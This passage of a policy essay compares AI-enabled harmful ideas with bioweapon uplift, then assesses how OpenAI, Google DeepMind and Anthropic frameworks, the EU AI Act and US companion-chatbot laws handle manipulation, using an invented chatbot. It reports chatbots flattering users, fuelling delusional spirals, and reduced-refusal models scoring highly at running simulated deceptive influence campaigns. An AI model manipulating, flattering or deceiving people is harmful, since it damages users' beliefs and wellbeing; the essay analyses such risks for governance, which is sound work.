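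AI might also help more with the weapon, since it can't make publishing an idea much easier than it already is. If AI made each of the five steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, roughly the estimate for a typical task in the biology trial, each step's chance of success would rise from 50% to 70%, and the chance of completing all five would rise from 3% to 17% (0.7⁵). *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit group that ran the trial, also treats success on the core tasks as the product of success on each.

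This multiplication probably exaggerates the effect. Hong and colleagues' model estimated that performance on the three core tasks together improved by a factor of only about 1.3, with high uncertainty. Lack of laboratory skill is also just one obstacle to an attack. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold improvement in a future trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

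The best reason to worry about ideas is that each attempt takes little effort, so an AI might release thousands. If one idea in 1,000 spread by itself and did as much damage as the weapon, someone who released 32 ideas would have about a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, the same as someone who made one attempt at the weapon.

Nobody knows whether the right figure is one in 1,000 or one in a billion. The Xhosa cattle-killing shows that it is not zero, at least for a society already in a desperate state. The calculation also assumes that each new idea has an independent chance of succeeding. If ideas usually fail for the same reason, for example because people balk at any instruction that would ruin them, then the thousandth attempt is hardly more likely to work than the first.

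### When one harm makes another worse

Treating harmful ideas and weapons as alternatives can be misleading, because AI could contribute to both. Bales argues that AI may cause many harms at once, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, unemployment and easier access to weapons, and that together they could do much more damage than they would separately. He calls this a polycrisis.

His main reason is that some harms weaken a society's ability to deal with other harms. Inequality can cause unrest, and rich people may do little about problems their money protects them from. A series of emergencies can exhaust institutions. For example, the Covid pandemic left Britain's health system with little spare capacity. Disinformation can prevent people from agreeing on what the problem is.

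Suppose the idea in the invented comparison also convinces many people that health officials are lying, and their refusal to cooperate doubles the deaths if somebody uses the weapon. This would add a 3% chance of losing another 1 billion days, or 31 million days on average, which is 31 times the idea's direct harm. Yet in a normal year, distrust of officials might not harm most of the people who held it.

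Bales deliberately looks at how things could go wrong and doesn't claim that a polycrisis is likely. He accepts that harms can offset each other, as when a dramatic accident leads to better regulation. He also thinks disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results so far. However, his argument applies to ideas with much weaker effects than the argument about ease requires. An idea that only makes people slower to believe a true warning could still be very harmful if it spread shortly before the warning came.

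## How severe manipulation must be before companies and laws act

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of dangerous abilities that can delay a model's release. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list. The companies disagreed mainly about how bad manipulation could get and how quickly.

An invented example helps to compare their rules with each other and with the law. Over a year, a company's chatbot has two effects that the company did not intend. It moves each of its 100 million users 2 points on a 100-point scale towards believing that doctors hide the truth from patients. It also causes 1,000 of them (one in 100,000) to develop delusions so severe that they need hospital treatment, and 60 of those people die.

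### OpenAI's definition of severe harm

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A risk must meet five criteria before OpenAI closely tracks the ability behind it and holds back models that have too much of that ability until safeguards are ready. The last column of the table is a rough judgement of how the invented chatbot would do on these criteria.

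| Criterion | Meaning | Invented chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | AI could lead to severe harm by some identifiable path | Yes |
| Measurable | Tests can track the potential for that harm | Partly, since tests measure beliefs better than injuries |
| Severe | The harm could reach the level defined above | Just short, with 1,000 people gravely harmed |
| Net new | Nobody could do this with the tools of 2021 | Probably |
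| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly put it right | Mostly no |

The financial test would not help much, because the small shift in belief would have to cost each of the 100 million users $2,000 for the total to reach $200 billion.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not say which criteria they fail to meet. It added that many of these risks need society-wide solutions. OpenAI instead bans the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying, investigates covert influence operations, studies how its models affect users emotionally, and supports standards for labelling where media came from. None of these measures sets a level of persuasiveness at which OpenAI would hold back a model.

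The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found the argument unconvincing. In his review of the change, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he notes that the earlier version had a "critical" level for a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. He argues that no society could cope with such a model, even with advance warning, and that a company should measure a risk long before it becomes a problem. The persuasion experiments found nothing close to that level. But OpenAI tracks other abilities before they become dangerous, so current models' limits are a poor reason to stop measuring persuasion.

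OpenAI put harmful manipulation back into its rules in May 2026, in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with European and Californian law. The framework lists manipulation beside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but only the other three have tiers that describe increasingly dangerous models. OpenAI thinks it can deal with manipulation better by monitoring a model after release than by testing it beforehand.

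The document also has a much lower threshold for severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. The hypothetical chatbot contributed to 60 deaths in 60 separate conversations, and it is unclear whether harm from one faulty model counts as one incident. OpenAI (2026) still calls the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach, and applied it in August 2026 when warning that an upcoming model might have critical hacking abilities.

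### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced its threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. The threshold covered models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The current version, in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), also requires that such misuse would reasonably result in extra harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. DeepMind gives no number for "severe" and calls the threshold exploratory.

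If a model reached the threshold, DeepMind would have to produce a safety case, an argument that safeguards had made the risk acceptable, before releasing the model outside the company. DeepMind recommends only moderate security against theft of the model, because manipulation does harm more slowly than other threats and society can defend itself.

Google DeepMind (2026) tests for manipulation with human participants. Researchers measure each person's attitude, then randomly assign them to use no AI, talk to a model that has not been explicitly told to manipulate them, or talk to one that has. The researchers then measure attitudes again and look at what people do. They track both how often the model attempts manipulation and how well it works.

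Tests on real people are a good way to measure changes in belief, but researchers can't ethically let participants come to severe harm. So someone has to judge whether a shift in belief seen in a study would lead to severe harm outside it.

The threshold has two gaps that matter for the invented chatbot. First, it applies to misuse, so it leaves out a chatbot that harms people by accident. Second, DeepMind has a lower level for weapons, covering harm that is "significant but not severe", but none for manipulation. It has said it may add lower levels for other risks.

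### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic also divides its rules between a voluntary policy and a legal one. Its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) addresses catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". The policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, automated research and sabotage by AI systems, but not persuasion. Anthropic's legal compliance framework, first published in December 2025, does cover harmful manipulation (Anthropic, 2026).

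That framework has two tiers. A model reaches the first if it can automate more than half of the steps needed to set up an influence campaign that normally requires several sophisticated actors. It reaches the second if it can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight and can build relationships, exploit trust, and change people's beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

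In September 2026, Anthropic reported a test in which models ran two campaigns on simulated social media, each lasting several weeks. One aimed to discourage people from voting for a candidate, and the other to inflame divisions between groups. The simulation banned accounts and limited posting, as real platforms do. Anthropic used versions of its models that had less training to refuse harmful requests.

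| Model | Discouraging voters (median score out of 32) | Inflaming divisions (median score out of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Mythos 5.1 scored in the range for the second tier, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive. The model scored close to the test's maximum, and Claude simulated its targets, so nobody knows whether real people would have trusted it or changed their minds. The normal versions of the models refused to run either campaign.

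Anthropic is right to be cautious about simulated people, but this caution leaves the question of its own threshold unanswered. Human studies like DeepMind's could provide part of the answer.

### What European law prohibits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI outright, and its ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025. The test has three parts:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
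2. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably weakening their ability to make an informed decision. As a result, people make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
3. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

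Article 5 has no minimum number of victims, so harm to one person could be enough. A regulator also doesn't have to show that the company meant to cause harm. In the case of the invented chatbot, the first step would be hard to prove, because the company might argue that the flattery was a side effect of training and not a "purposefully" manipulative technique. A case based on the small shift in belief would probably fail at the second step, unless the shift changed what people decided to do.

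A different part of European law requires companies that build the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how. The Code lists harmful manipulation among four risks that signatories must always examine, and describes it as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make important decisions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), signatories decide whether to develop or release a model based on whether its systemic risks are acceptable.

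Of these rules, the Code is best suited to small shifts across a whole population. But it lets companies set their own thresholds, so OpenAI can list the risk without defining any tiers for it. The Code also states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the law. The legal duties behind it have applied since August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine companies for breaking them.

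### State laws on companion chatbots

American states have mostly regulated chatbots that imitate a relationship. Davis Polk's *California And New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* (2025) describes New York and California as the first states to put special duties on these products. Maine, Texas and Utah had only required chatbots to disclose that they are not human. Georgia, Oregon and Washington have since passed laws similar to New York's latest one, according to Sheppard's *New York Takes A.I.(m) At AI Chatbots That Interact With Kids* (2026).

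| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| New York's first law | In force since 5 November 2025 | Refer suicidal users to help, and remind everyone at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human |
| California's SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Disclose that users are talking to AI, follow a protocol on suicide and self-harm, and add safeguards for known minors |
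| California's "Adam's Law" | Signed 10 September 2026 | Check ages, assess risks to children before release, and limit children to two hours a day by default |
| New York's second law | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Keep 12 "unsafe" features away from under-18s |

The two laws already in force, in New York and California, give the most protection to people who talk about suicide. Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards For AI Companions Are Now In Effect* reports that companies can be fined up to $15,000 a day for ignoring New York's law. Both laws exempt many chatbots used for customer service and office work. Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* warns that it may be hard to tell which chatbots are exempt as they take on more purposes.

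The laws would do little for an adult like Allan Brooks, who spent three weeks believing he had made a great discovery. He knew he was talking to software. Spiralists also know this, and a reminder that a chatbot isn't human does not contradict their belief that it is conscious.

The newer laws come closer to addressing the causes of delusional spirals, but only for children. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains that Adam's Law requires a chatbot's long-term memory to be off by default, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and over. The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* lists flattery, sycophancy, claims of human emotions and encouragement of secrecy among the features that New York will ban.

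### Which rules would cover the invented chatbot

| Rule | Small shift in 100 million people | Grave harm to 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | No | No |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Listed only as a deliberate campaign, with no tiers | Unclear, because the deaths were separate |
| DeepMind's manipulation threshold | No, the change is not substantial | No, nobody misused the model |
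| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* | No | No |
| Anthropic's compliance framework | Only if the model could run a campaign | Only if the model could run a campaign |
| Article 5 of the AI Act | Probably not | Possibly |
| EU Code of Practice | Possibly, but the company sets the threshold | Less likely |
| State laws in force | No | Mainly for users who express suicidal thoughts |

Changing the company's intention would matter more than changing the numbers. If somebody had deliberately used the same chatbot to turn people against doctors, with the same results, the Code would clearly apply, a violation of Article 5 would be easier to prove, and DeepMind would at least have to consider whether its model had crossed the threshold. But the most serious documented harm from chatbots occurred in delusional spirals, and it was accidental.

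None of the rules depends on whether people pass a harmful idea on. A regulator could consider spread when judging how many people are at risk, but the rules formally treat an idea with a reproduction number of 1.2 the same as one that stays with a single user.

### The case against stricter limits

Stricter limits on persuasion could block lawful speech and good advice. A chatbot that persuades a smoker to quit, or a frightened patient to have an operation, substantially changes belief and behaviour in a high-stakes context. The chatbots that reduced belief in conspiracy theories were about as persuasive as those that increased it, so a cap on persuasiveness would have stopped both. In the United States, the government generally may not ban speech just because it changes people's minds.

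Precise rules are hard to write. New York's second law, for example, doesn't define "flattery or sycophancy", so a company can't be sure whether its chatbot may praise a child's homework. In the Associated Press's *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026), the policy analyst Justine Gluck asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

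Some of the law's bans could harm the children it protects. According to The Indian Express, a chatbot may not use what a child told it about their health or wellbeing in an earlier session, or ask unprompted questions about their feelings. If a teenager mentioned suicide on Monday, these bans, read literally, could stop the chatbot from asking on Tuesday how they feel. But the ban on using earlier conversations could also protect some children, because it would make it harder for a delusion to continue from one chat to the next.

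These objections are strongest against rules that restrict persuasion itself. They are weaker against Article 5 because it requires both a manipulative technique and significant harm, and because the Act's preamble excludes ordinary lawful advertising. But a test based on technique can miss a chatbot that misleads people by selecting true facts, as some chatbots did in the conspiracy experiments.

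### Harm that builds up slowly

Other critics could object that the limits are too loose, because several company thresholds suit explosions and epidemics better than harm that builds up gradually. If the invented chatbot harms 1,000 people in a year, or about three a day, no single day looks like a disaster. After three years, the total is 3,000, which would count as "thousands" under OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The small shift in belief could do even more damage. If it led one in 10,000 users to delay treatment they needed, 10,000 people would be affected.

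OpenAI and DeepMind can reasonably reply that slow harm leaves time to respond, and that a company can correct a chatbot, while nobody can recall a released virus. OpenAI withdrew its unusually flattering version of GPT-4o within days. However, a company can only correct harm it knows about, and in that case users had noticed the flattery at once.

The hypothetical harm would be hard to detect. Suppose that 25 in every 100,000 of the chatbot's users, or 25,000 people, would have had a first psychotic episode that year anyway, and the chatbot raises the number to 26,000. Random variation would be only a few hundred cases, so the extra 1,000 would be detectable if the company knew exactly how many cases to expect. But it would need to know that number to within about 4%, and the rate among chatbot users may differ from the rate in the general population by much more than that.

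The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts harms that accumulate over time. Companies could also account for such harms by setting a limit on the estimated number of people a model gravely harms in a year, however many conversations are involved. To estimate this number, they would need to compare similar users who received different versions of a chatbot and follow them for months. From 2027, California will require companion chatbot operators to report crisis referrals every year. These reports could help track suicidal users but would miss people whose delusions never led them to mention suicide.
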